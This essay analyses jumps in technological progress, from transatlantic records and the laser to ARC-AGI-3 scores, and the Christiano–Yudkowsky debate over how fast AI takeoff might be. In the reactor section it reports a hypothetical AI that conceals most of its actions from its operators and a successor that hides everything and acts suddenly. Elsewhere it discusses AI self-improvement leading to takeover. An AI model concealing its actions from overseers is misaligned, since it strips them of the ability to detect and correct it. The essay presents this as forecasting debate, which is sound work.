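In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding Atlantic liner in 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Even that overstates the lead, because it compares a momentary top speed with an average over thousands of miles. In fact, the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years their range increased and their speed rose faster than that of ships, but this had no effect on the speed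 record for crossing the Atlantic.

By 1919 the best aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had improved gradually for sixteen years, but the record for crossing speed jumped in a single day by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at its earlier rate.

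In a ballistic missile, physics ties range and speed together. The engines burn only at the start, after which the missile coasts like a thrown ball, so it has to be fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees (the angle that carries it furthest) covers a distance $R$ at an average speed over the ground of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}},$$

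where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this gives about 6,900 knots, in line with Grace's figure of roughly 7,000. A slower missile lands in the sea. In 1945 the fastest aircraft crossing averaged 288 knots, so unless aeroplanes improved enormously, the first missile to cross was bound to beat them by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7 did so in 1957 at about 10,000 knots, some 500 years ahead of trend.

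A forecaster who looked only at the Atlantic record would have missed both jumps. Someone who followed aircraft could have estimated when their range would reach 1,600 miles, then projected their speed to that date. People did expect the flight, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it before the First World War. The missile was also foreseeable, because rockets were already much faster than aeroplanes fifteen years before a rocket could cross an ocean. Germany's V-2 reached a height of 85 kilometres in 1942. On a 45-degree path, a rocket's range is four times its peak height, so the V-2 would have travelled about 340 kilometres at an average speed of 2,500 knots.

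A threshold produces a jump in a record only if the new technology is improving faster than the old one and the threshold keeps it out of the record until it is well ahead. If aeroplanes had improved as fast as rockets, missiles would have caused at most a small jump when they entered the record. The first Atlantic cable also fits this pattern, because telegraphs already worked on land.

Other jumps had no such underlying trend. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 degrees above absolute zero in 1986 to more than 90 in 1987. Extrapolation could not have predicted this jump. Temperature was itself the quantity of interest, no entry requirement had hidden earlier progress, and physicists had understood the prevailing theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 degrees.

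### Sudden scores on AI tests

Pass-or-fail tests of AI can have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If its error rate per step starts at 20 percent and halves every year, its pass rate rises from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent in successive years. The model goes from almost always failing to passing more than a third of the time in two years, although its progress on each step is steady. The change is real for a customer who needs all 20 steps, just as travellers in 1919 really could cross the Atlantic in 16 hours, but it is a poor guide to how fast the underlying skill improved.

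ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, shows how large such a jump can look. François Chollet of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores took four years to rise from 0 to 5 percent, and that OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 56 years. Chollet called it a "step-function increase" in ability. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Spending also mattered, as it does with buildings. A run that used 172 times as much computing scored 87.5 percent.

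The foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best model scored 0.5 percent at release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup in November.

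These scores are graded rather than pass-or-fail, but the scoring rule can still exaggerate sudden progress. For each level a model completes, the rule divides the number of moves a typical successful human needs by the number the model needs and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. If a model went from needing four times as many moves as the human to twice as many and then the same number, its score would rise from 6 percent to 25 percent and then 100 percent.

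But squaring probably isn't the main explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that has grasped a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to still need more moves than people after they could solve the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when Claude Opus 5 raised the record in July, it solved five new games, four of them at or above the human level.

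The order of the levels matters more. A player must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each level it reaches, and plays as efficiently as a human when it succeeds. Its expected score is then

$$E = \frac{p + 2p^2 + 3p^3 + 4p^4 + 5p^5}{15}.$$

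Inverting this formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise comes from the scoring. The July scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last column is only as reliable as the simple assumptions behind it.

| 2026 | Model | Score, standard setup | Implied chance of solving each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 42% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 70% |
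| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 88% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 94% |

The score rises most between late July and September, but the implied chance rises most before then. Correcting for the rule therefore moves the period of fastest progress earlier. An increase from 7 to 70 percent in four months is still very fast. The rise from 7.8 to 30.2 percent within July is less dramatic than it looks, because Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored around 20 percent, according to The Decoder.

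The test also has something like the range requirement for aircraft, because a model needs to remember what it has learned about a game and the standard setup preserves only the notes it writes for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in a run that discarded its reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that the same model beat Opus 5 when the software kept the reasoning and summarised older material. With similar support, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and its score at the lowest reasoning setting rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. By September, the standard score therefore depended heavily on how well a model performed without its earlier reasoning.

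Researchers disagree about what else holds models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had ruled out perception as a limit on frontier models, partly because of an experiment with a *harness*, software that manages a model's memory and tools. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 percent with a harness built at Duke University. The harness let the model use an ability it already had. In another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. The Duke researchers had designed the harness around three other public games, so its usefulness may not have carried over to this one.

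By July, better harnesses had raised scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing the models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 percent, up from 13 percent without the harness. These scores are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Zeng and colleagues also reran poor results with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score.

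Much of the necessary skill therefore seems to have been present some months before it showed up in the standard scores, and a forecaster who tracked results with good harnesses would have had some warning. ARC Prize nonetheless calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. Astra's standard score was double the July record under the same restrictions on memory, which is evidence of a real and rapid gain. It is harder to say whether that gain was a jump or part of a steep climb, because the test was less than six months old and had no established trend for comparison.

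## The argument that a weaker version comes first

In 2018 Christiano gave a general reason to expect weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrives. He argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a better one, so someone will usually build it earlier, and that a general AI somewhat worse than the most powerful systems would have almost as large an impact on the world. He thought this argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

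Investors also have a reason to pay for the weaker version. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much money would presumably have bought an AI that could at least transform the economy, and its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. So Christiano expects someone would already have built the weaker AI.

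In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in a debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls "complicated, protracted, and indirect". Christiano added that valuable technologies generally take a lot of work, and that the more a goal is worth, the more people are already competing to reach it. He argued that those people will have found most of the easy improvements, so nobody can get far ahead with one clever idea.

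A takeoff can be slow even if weaker AI has a notably smaller impact than the AI that follows it. Suppose world output grows by 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If output instead grows by 3, 3, 3 and 50 percent before the year in which it doubles, it grows only 64 percent over the first four years, and the takeoff is fast. A slow takeoff therefore requires weaker systems to have a big effect on growth for roughly two or three years beforehand. Christiano thought the gap between AI that could produce 50 percent growth and AI that could produce 100 percent was probably a matter of years. Yudkowsky expected hardly any run-up, with growth staying at around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone.

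### What first versions were like

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns in the history of inventions such as the telegraph, the laser and the transistor. The first version almost always has very little practical use. Progress then speeds up. Less famous but substantial advances tend to come shortly before a major one. Experts disagree about which methods will work until one succeeds.

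The laser fits all four. Theodore Maiman won the race to build one in 1960, with a design that few researchers in the race had expected to work. Its spot was too faint to photograph for publication. Within 18 months surgeons had used lasers successfully on eyes. The highest intensity available from artificial light had doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after 1960 it doubled about every six months for over fifteen years. In fifteen years, that pace multiplies intensity by about a billion, while the old pace would have multiplied it by less than three. But progress had also sped up before the laser, with new electrical lamps by the 1930s and, in the early 1940s, the argon flash, which gets its light from an explosion.

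Maiman's rivals were working on designs with clearer practical value that were much harder to get right. This suggests that first versions are so poor because a builder who only wants to show that something is possible can ignore everything else a customer would want. Alcock and Brown needed range above all in 1919, so they took the shortest reasonable route across the Atlantic, and they crash-landed in Ireland. The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient.

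The steam engine is a more favourable case for Christiano. Denis Papin's and Thomas Savery's earlier steam devices were close to useless, but mine owners would pay for Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 because it pumped out water. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, steam engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories and about a hundred in ships and locomotives. A weak version therefore earned money in one niche for decades before stronger versions changed the rest of the economy.

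These cases are good evidence that a worse version comes first, but much weaker evidence that it has almost as large an impact as the better versions that follow. A laser too dim to photograph had practically no impact, and even Newcomen's engine had a small fraction of the impact of later engines. Christiano can reply that a technology must be moderately useful at some point on its way from useless to transformative. That seems right, but how long this stage lasts varies a lot. Lasers had their first practical uses within two years, while steam engines stayed moderately useful for most of a century.

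Korzekwa warns that he did not check the patterns rigorously, and thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Many of his cases began as suggestions for AI Impacts' list of possible jumps, so they favour inventions with a clear first version and an obvious measure of progress, and AI may have neither. Computer chips are a counterexample to the claim that progress speeds up after a major advance, because they improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology. The pattern of rapid progress before a major advance may only reflect when the inventions appeared, since so much technology was accelerating between 1700 and 2000 that almost any invention from that period came after unusually fast progress.

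### The Wright brothers and crowded fields

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think the Wright brothers' aeroplane supports their side.

Yudkowsky thinks the Wright brothers had found a *secret*, the investor Peter Thiel's term for important knowledge that hardly anyone else has. They had built earlier machines, but none was an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast. He thinks major advances often happen away from where most of the money is going. In 1903 the world was spending a great deal on ships and railways and almost nothing on aeroplanes. By the same reasoning, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI research and the decisive prototype could still come from a small project elsewhere.

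Christiano argues that the Wright brothers could lead the field because early aeroplanes were worth so little that few other people were working on flight. Their machine needed years of improvement before it mattered, and as it improved, aviation became an industry with many competitors.

The record favours Christiano on impact. After the Wright brothers' first flight, aeroplanes needed sixteen more years of work, much of it by other people, before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop. But the Wrights seemed to know something their rivals didn't. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine, and it crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. So a small team can beat a richer one to a new capability, but the case doesn't support the further idea that the small team can change the world with it before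 anyone catches up.

Penicillin is a harder case for the premise about competition. A drug that cured serious infections was obviously valuable, yet penicillin's development stalled for about ten years, largely because scientists doubted or misunderstood what it could do. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection anyway. Evidently, a valuable goal doesn't guarantee that many people will be working on the right way to reach it.

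Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered some evidence that such secrets are rare. Thiel has invested in many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any of them had come close to achieving its plan. (The rocket company SpaceX, in which Thiel's fund invested in 2008, is arguably an exception.) If important secrets were common, an investor who specialises in looking for them should have found more.

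The best AI example of a large, inexpensive jump in performance is the board game Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, on a scale that rates players by their results against one another. In 2017 DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, so the program was 11 years ahead of trend. After allowing for extra hardware and problems with the ratings, Christiano put the lead at about ten years, which only just counts as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

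Christiano attributes the leap to neglect. Earlier Go programs were often the work of one programmer or a very small team, and DeepMind brought a large team and far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but DeepMind still got ahead because nobody else was building that particular kind of system. He also suspected that people had chosen a measure in hindsight that made the result look predictable. The example supports Christiano's claim that neglected fields are the ones that leap. It is less useful for deciding which parts of AI are neglected now, since a field that seems crowded can still contain problems that few people work on.

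### Why nuclear weapons were an exception

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. In a small lump of material, most of the neutrons escape before they hit anything, so the reaction dies out. Above the *critical mass*, which depends on the material's shape and density, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction grows. A tenth of the critical mass would not produce a nuclear explosion, so engineers had no series of small atomic bombs to enlarge over several decades.

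The source of energy was also new, which is why explosive power jumped so far. But new physics can't be the whole explanation. The laser also used a new principle and had an enormous advantage over earlier lights, but the first one had no practical use.

Korzekwa attributes much of the difference to cost and urgency. The Manhattan Project needed a weapon quickly and in secret, and the material for it was extremely scarce. Its scientists therefore solved many of the practical problems before they tested the basic principle. He thinks that without those pressures they would probably have started with a test device that was useless as a weapon.

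The critical mass ruled out a first atomic bomb with a feeble explosion, which is one objection to this argument. But a bomb can also be useless because it is too big to carry. The first version of the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, produced a huge explosion but was far too large for any aircraft.

Concentrated spending also mattered. Christiano roughly estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of the American total. One government could therefore pay for every step from the laboratory to a working weapon without selling anything along the way.

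AI shares some of these features and lacks others. It has no known critical mass, because a model trained with a tenth of the computing power still works, though less well. Chips are scarce and the largest training runs are very expensive, but developers can first test an idea cheaply on a small model, which the bomb's designers could not do with a small lump of uranium.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether AI involves anything like new physics. Shah said that someone in 1800 who heard about a future bomb based on entirely new physics should have raised their estimate of how destructive it might be. He saw no equivalent in AI, where he expected existing methods to keep scaling up. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depended on something deeper than what neural networks had at the time. Neural networks of broadly the same family have since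 become far more general, which is some evidence for Shah's view, though a different and much better method could still appear.

The closest resemblance is that money is concentrated, with a few companies doing most of the frontier work. However, these companies compete and sell what they make, so they have a strong incentive to release intermediate versions. A secret government project would have less reason to release them, so Korzekwa allows that a multi-billion-dollar state effort could produce a first version that is already dangerous or of great strategic value.

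### The reactor an hour before

In his main reply, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that they must be useful or must come much earlier. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the pile was a weaker version with nearly all of the technology but no practical value.

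Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. A design with $k = 0.999$ hardly differs from one with $k = 1.001$. But after 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first design and grown by about the same factor in the second.

Yudkowsky gave other examples in which having most of a technology brings very little of the benefit. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He said a car that can drive itself in 99 percent of situations is almost worthless economically. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. A successor that could hide everything might act at once, and its operators would have seen no smaller version of the same behaviour.

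Later events have weakened the car example. In 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, within chosen areas of a limited number of cities. As with Newcomen's engine at the mine, an incomplete technology was useful where its limitations mattered less. Yudkowsky had pointed out that limited driverless cars could work in a city built around them, but he doubted that regulators and builders would allow one. The example of the AI that hides its actions is harder to answer, because the weaker system has a reason to conceal what it can do.

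The reactor also shows that a precursor can give good warning without being useful. If a source adds $S$ neutrons in each generation and $k$ is below 1, the number in the pile settles at

$$N = S(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}.$$

The neutron count is ten times the source at $k = 0.9$, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. As the physicists in Chicago added layers to the pile, they measured the rising neutron count and used it to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Someone watching only for enough power to light a bulb would have had no warning.

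In reply, Christiano considers how long any given AI would need, with no human help, to improve itself until it was far beyond human ability. For the systems of 2021, that might have been an absurdly long time. He expects this time to fall fairly smoothly, perhaps halving each year. In that case, an AI that needs a day comes about five years after one that needs a month, and the earlier system would have finished long before the later one existed. AI should therefore take over from human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If AI's abilities had been doubling once a year, they might then double in six months, and after that in three.

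The argument's weak point is its assumption that the time an AI needs to improve itself falls smoothly from a very large number. Yudkowsky believes an AI may be unable to improve itself at all until it gains some missing ability, and then be able to do it quickly. The time would drop from infinity to something short, with no slow systems in between. The reactor example shows that a tiny change in design can separate decline from growth, but growth just above the threshold is slow, and a reactor becomes dangerous only if $k$ keeps rising. The example doesn't settle the matter, because how fast the equivalent number rises in AI is an empirical question.

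Christiano also described a way his own argument could fail. If people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started doing so, he thought a very abrupt takeoff was likely, because all the delayed improvement would arrive together.

### What has happened since 2021

When the two men argued, OpenAI had recently shown Codex, a model that writes code. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but "still not useful". He expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually, and to speed up programming significantly before AI could transform the world. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

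Coding assistants developed much as Christiano expected. GitHub began charging for one based on Codex in 2022. GPT-4 had a time horizon of only a few minutes, but it was part of a popular paid product in 2023. By the spring of 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. The weaker systems were valuable for years before the stronger ones existed, and revenue from the weaker systems helped fund the stronger ones.

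The increase was steep near the end, and at Anthropic almost all of it took place in about fifteen months. The share measures how much one company used its own product, and use can rise suddenly when a steadily improving tool becomes good enough to rely on. Still, a forecaster who saw the tiny share in early 2025 and expected another decade of gradual adoption would have been badly wrong.

Spending has also moved in the direction Christiano predicted. He described companies putting trillions of dollars into AI and its hardware before the most powerful systems arrive, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By 2026 spending had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, still short of trillions but far above Christiano's 2021 figure of roughly $10 billion a year for AI research.

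Yudkowsky's forecast about mathematics was better than Christiano's. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence that Yudkowsky judged the pace of progress better, though both had thought the result unlikely. It is hardly evidence that useful precursors are rare, because companies had been selling weaker models from the same line of work for years.

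The record since 2021 therefore supports the premise that weaker AI comes first and is worth having. It tests the premise about impact only at low levels of impact, because growth in world output is still far below the rates in Christiano's definition. It is also weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it might seem, because he said in 2021 that he knew little about the period before the most powerful systems. Christiano reasonably complained that someone who makes few predictions about that period can't claim its surprises as support for their view.

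Developers began using AI in their own research as soon as it helped, so they have avoided the situation in which Christiano thought an abrupt takeoff was likely. He also described a stage at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, with the next doubling perhaps six months later. As of August 2026, Anthropic did not believe its own research had reached that stage, so the period over which he and Yudkowsky most disagreed had probably not begun.

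## Whether ships and buildings are a fair comparison for AI

Christiano's argument relies on the record of older technologies, and its critics question whether ships, bridges and buildings can show anything about machine intelligence. In September 2021, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Rohin Shah about how far a forecaster should depart from the historical average because of a few facts about AI. A short calculation makes their disagreement fairly precise.

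### The superbomb and the bookshop

Bensinger imagined an alien who visits the year 1800 and reveals that new physics will one day let people build bombs that can level cities. He thought the chance that such a bomb would also ignite the atmosphere, or destroy the Earth in some other way, depends on how the bomb works, and that the history of boat and building sizes is almost no evidence about it. Even a very rough physical calculation, in his view, would be more informative. He also saw no mechanism that could make the first version of every technology weak, since nothing in physics depends on what people find impressive.

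Bensinger reasoned the same way about AI. Humans learned biochemistry and particle physics although their ancestors never needed either, and he thought building an AI with the same general ability would be like inventing a new human. He compared a forecaster who knows this, but still asks how often new technologies take over the world, to someone who goes to a bookshop and worries that most shops don't sell books.

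Shah gave the record more weight. Suppose that in a great many unrelated fields, new discoveries hardly ever have a large immediate impact. There may be a common cause that nobody has identified, and a forecaster can expect it to operate in the next field too. If one past technology in twenty had a sudden impact, a new one starts with a chance of about 5 percent, and specific evidence then raises or lowers it. (The one in twenty was Shah's supposition, not a count.)

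Shah gave the example of a random claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should give this less than a 10 percent chance. The chance rises a little if Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. The new physics behind the superbomb was strong evidence, like the haunted house, and Shah saw nothing comparable in AI.

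Holden Karnofsky gave a practical reason for keeping a base rate. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how they will revolutionise an industry, and whether each story is true also depends on facts about some physical domain. Karnofsky didn't see how he could give Bensinger's kind of leap more than a 5 percent chance without doing the same for all of those stories.

### Updating from one chance in twenty

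A 5 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a forecaster learns that AI has some feature $F$:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(F \mid \text{sudden})}{P(F \mid \text{not sudden})}.$$

The fraction is how common the feature is among technologies with a sudden impact, divided by how common it is among all the others. Nobody has measured this ratio, but suppose for illustration that it is six. The odds then become 6 to 19, a probability of 6/25, or 24 percent.

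| Ratio | Chance of sudden impact, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 171 | 90% |

Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's kind of scenario a 25 percent chance and thought 90 percent far too confident, but not someone who gave it 5 percent merely because AI research is fairly competitive. In the table's terms, Shah put the ratio near 1, Bensinger would have found a ratio of about 6 reasonable, and 90 percent confidence requires a ratio of 171.

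Suppose one shop in fifty sells books, and a visitor sees shelves of novels in 99 percent of bookshops but in only one other shop in a thousand. The shelves are then 990 times as likely in a bookshop as in another shop, and seeing them raises the chance that the shop sells books from 2 percent to about 95. Bensinger said that the base rate "just goes out the window" in such a case. Strictly, it stays in the calculation, but the evidence overwhelms it. The bookshop comparison therefore assumes that the evidence about AI is equally clear, which is what he needed to show.

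Historical cases give only a rough estimate of the ratio, because AI Impacts found just ten events with large, clear jumps. If three of the ten had some feature that 5 percent of other cases shared, the ratio would be six. One more or one fewer such case among the ten would make it eight or four, and the answer would range from 17 to 30 percent. No past technology had general intelligence, the feature that matters most to Bensinger, so the ratio for that feature has to come from a theory of how intelligence works, which the two sides disagree about.

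Nature sometimes provides strong evidence of what is possible before any technology exists. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that gravitational collapse could have powered the Sun for much less time than geologists thought the Earth had existed. A physicist who trusted the geologists had good reason to suspect an unknown, very powerful source of energy decades before anyone built a nuclear bomb. Bensinger treats the human brain as a similar clue. But the argument about the Sun worked because the known sources of energy were too weak, and nobody has a comparable calculation showing that larger neural networks must fall short of human reasoning.

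The starting figure of one in twenty is also open to dispute. Nuño Sempere pointed out that the rate was far higher in his sample, where 12 of 50 technologies had seemingly big discontinuities. Shah replied that Sempere counted jumps at any time in a technology's history, while the argument about AI concerns a jump around the point where it reaches human level. If a history has ten equal stages, each with the same chance of a jump, 12 in 50 overall means about 3 percent per stage. Shah also thought that sixty years of AI research had used up many of the easy advances, and that the disputed jump was much larger than the ones Sempere had counted.

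### Why jumps might be rare in crowded fields

Shah did not identify the common cause in 2021. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Shah co-wrote, suggests one. When thousands of people work on improving something, they divide the work into many smaller problems. If all the parts are necessary, the other parts soon limit the gains from a breakthrough on one. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel. Relative to its total, a sum of 100 independent contributions of similar size varies a tenth as much as a single contribution.

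Ship size is a poor comparison for AI, and computer chips are a better one. A single company could break the record for the largest ship by ordering one ship, whereas in AI many competitors spend heavily on the same goal.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, points out another difference. AI researchers' computing power has been growing exponentially, and a new idea may be more useful when there is more computing power to use it with. If researchers overlook an idea for ten years, its discovery could then cause a much bigger jump than it would have at the start. Ngo therefore suggests comparing AI with fields in which an essential resource was rapidly getting cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing. This seems a better reference class than ships, though Ngo doesn't report in the essay how often such fields jumped.

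The DeepMind paper accepts that a large enough change of methods could make the historical base rate irrelevant. It predicts fairly smooth progress relative to computing power, data and research effort, but makes no such prediction about progress per year. If AI became as good as expert researchers at machine learning, the paper says there is a significant chance of a large jump in progress relative to calendar time, because research effort would have surged.

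AI Impacts' base rate counts jumps measured in years, while the paper's claim is about jumps relative to inputs. A sudden burst of spending can cause a jump in years without a jump relative to the money spent, so the base rate may overstate how often technologies jump relative to their inputs. But takeoff could still be very fast even if progress were perfectly smooth relative to inputs.

### Hammers and hemlock

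Hanson and Yudkowsky had a more general version of this argument in 2008. Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. By these figures, their odds differed by a factor of more than 11.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson used the example of a hammer. Its weight and volume matter to someone carrying it in a toolkit, while its texture and colour matter to someone hanging it on a wall. A mask with the same texture and colour is similar to the hammer for decorating a room, but that similarity is irrelevant to packing a bag. So two things can differ in almost every detail and still be alike in the respects that matter to a given question. Hanson thought that economists who study growth and innovation had already worked out which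 respects matter for the arrival of machine minds, and that in those respects it resembled the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting such different events in one category nearly settles the conclusion in advance, and he asked what justified the category. A person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because other people who drank it died, but someone who knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles could predict it even if nobody had ever drunk it. He also noted that Hanson's list for the toolkit left out shape. A thin pin ten feet long has little weight or volume but is very awkward to carry, which people realise by picturing themselves packing it.

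Hanson answered that his categories were not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested the underlying ideas over decades. That is an advantage over Yudkowsky's ideas, which he had mostly worked out alone. However, the researchers had tested theirs on economies in which humans did all the inventing. Yudkowsky distrusted any trend extended past a change in whatever produced it. In such cases he trusted a model of the causes, though only for loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here".

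Under Hanson's test, which is reasonable here, ships are similar to AI for estimating how often engineers far exceed their own records, but not for predicting what happens when the product starts doing the engineering. A larger ship is no better at designing ships.

Neither man's approach has a clear record of success. Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson based that forecast on technological trends and the pessimism of older AI researchers, so its failure is only weak evidence against the economic approach. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write the first human-level AI by hand, but today's systems learn most of what they do from data.

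### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI development with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have very similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Evolution had no time to adapt the human brain separately to metallurgy, chemistry and reactor design. He concludes that a fairly small change to a brain can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers may come across a similar change.

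Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans dominant. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at technology or science, and an individual who passes on knowledge may gain hardly anything from it. Traits that evolution selects for improve gradually, but other traits can improve very suddenly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to grow more smoothly.

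Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let $q$ be the chance that evolution would have produced a leap like the human one simply because it was selecting for something else, even if intelligence does not naturally come in leaps. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{intelligence comes in leaps})}{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{it does not})} \le \frac{1}{q},$$

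because the top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom is at least $q$. If $q$ is one half, the human case can raise a 5 percent chance to at most about 10 percent. If $q$ is one tenth, it can raise it to 34 percent. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often aren't very probable to begin with, which amounts to saying that $q$ is small.

AI Impacts accepts Christiano's objection and adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to superior individual minds. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One such reason may be that before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. AI developers have never had this problem because they can save and copy a trained model.

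Ngo tested the objection by asking why other animals never developed advanced culture. He gave a 45 percent chance that the main reason was a lack of direct selection for it, which would support Christiano. He gave a 40 percent chance that culture isn't very useful to a species until its other mental abilities are nearly human, and a 15 percent chance that culture is too complex for a species below that level to acquire. Either of the last two explanations would suggest that ability can rise steeply even when someone is aiming for it.

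The 40 percent figure is based partly on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the expected length of the chain of learners is $1/(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 90 to 95 percent doubles the length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99 percent increases the length to 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase the value of culture. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. If each skill takes off at a different level of ability, the total number of skills may still grow smoothly.

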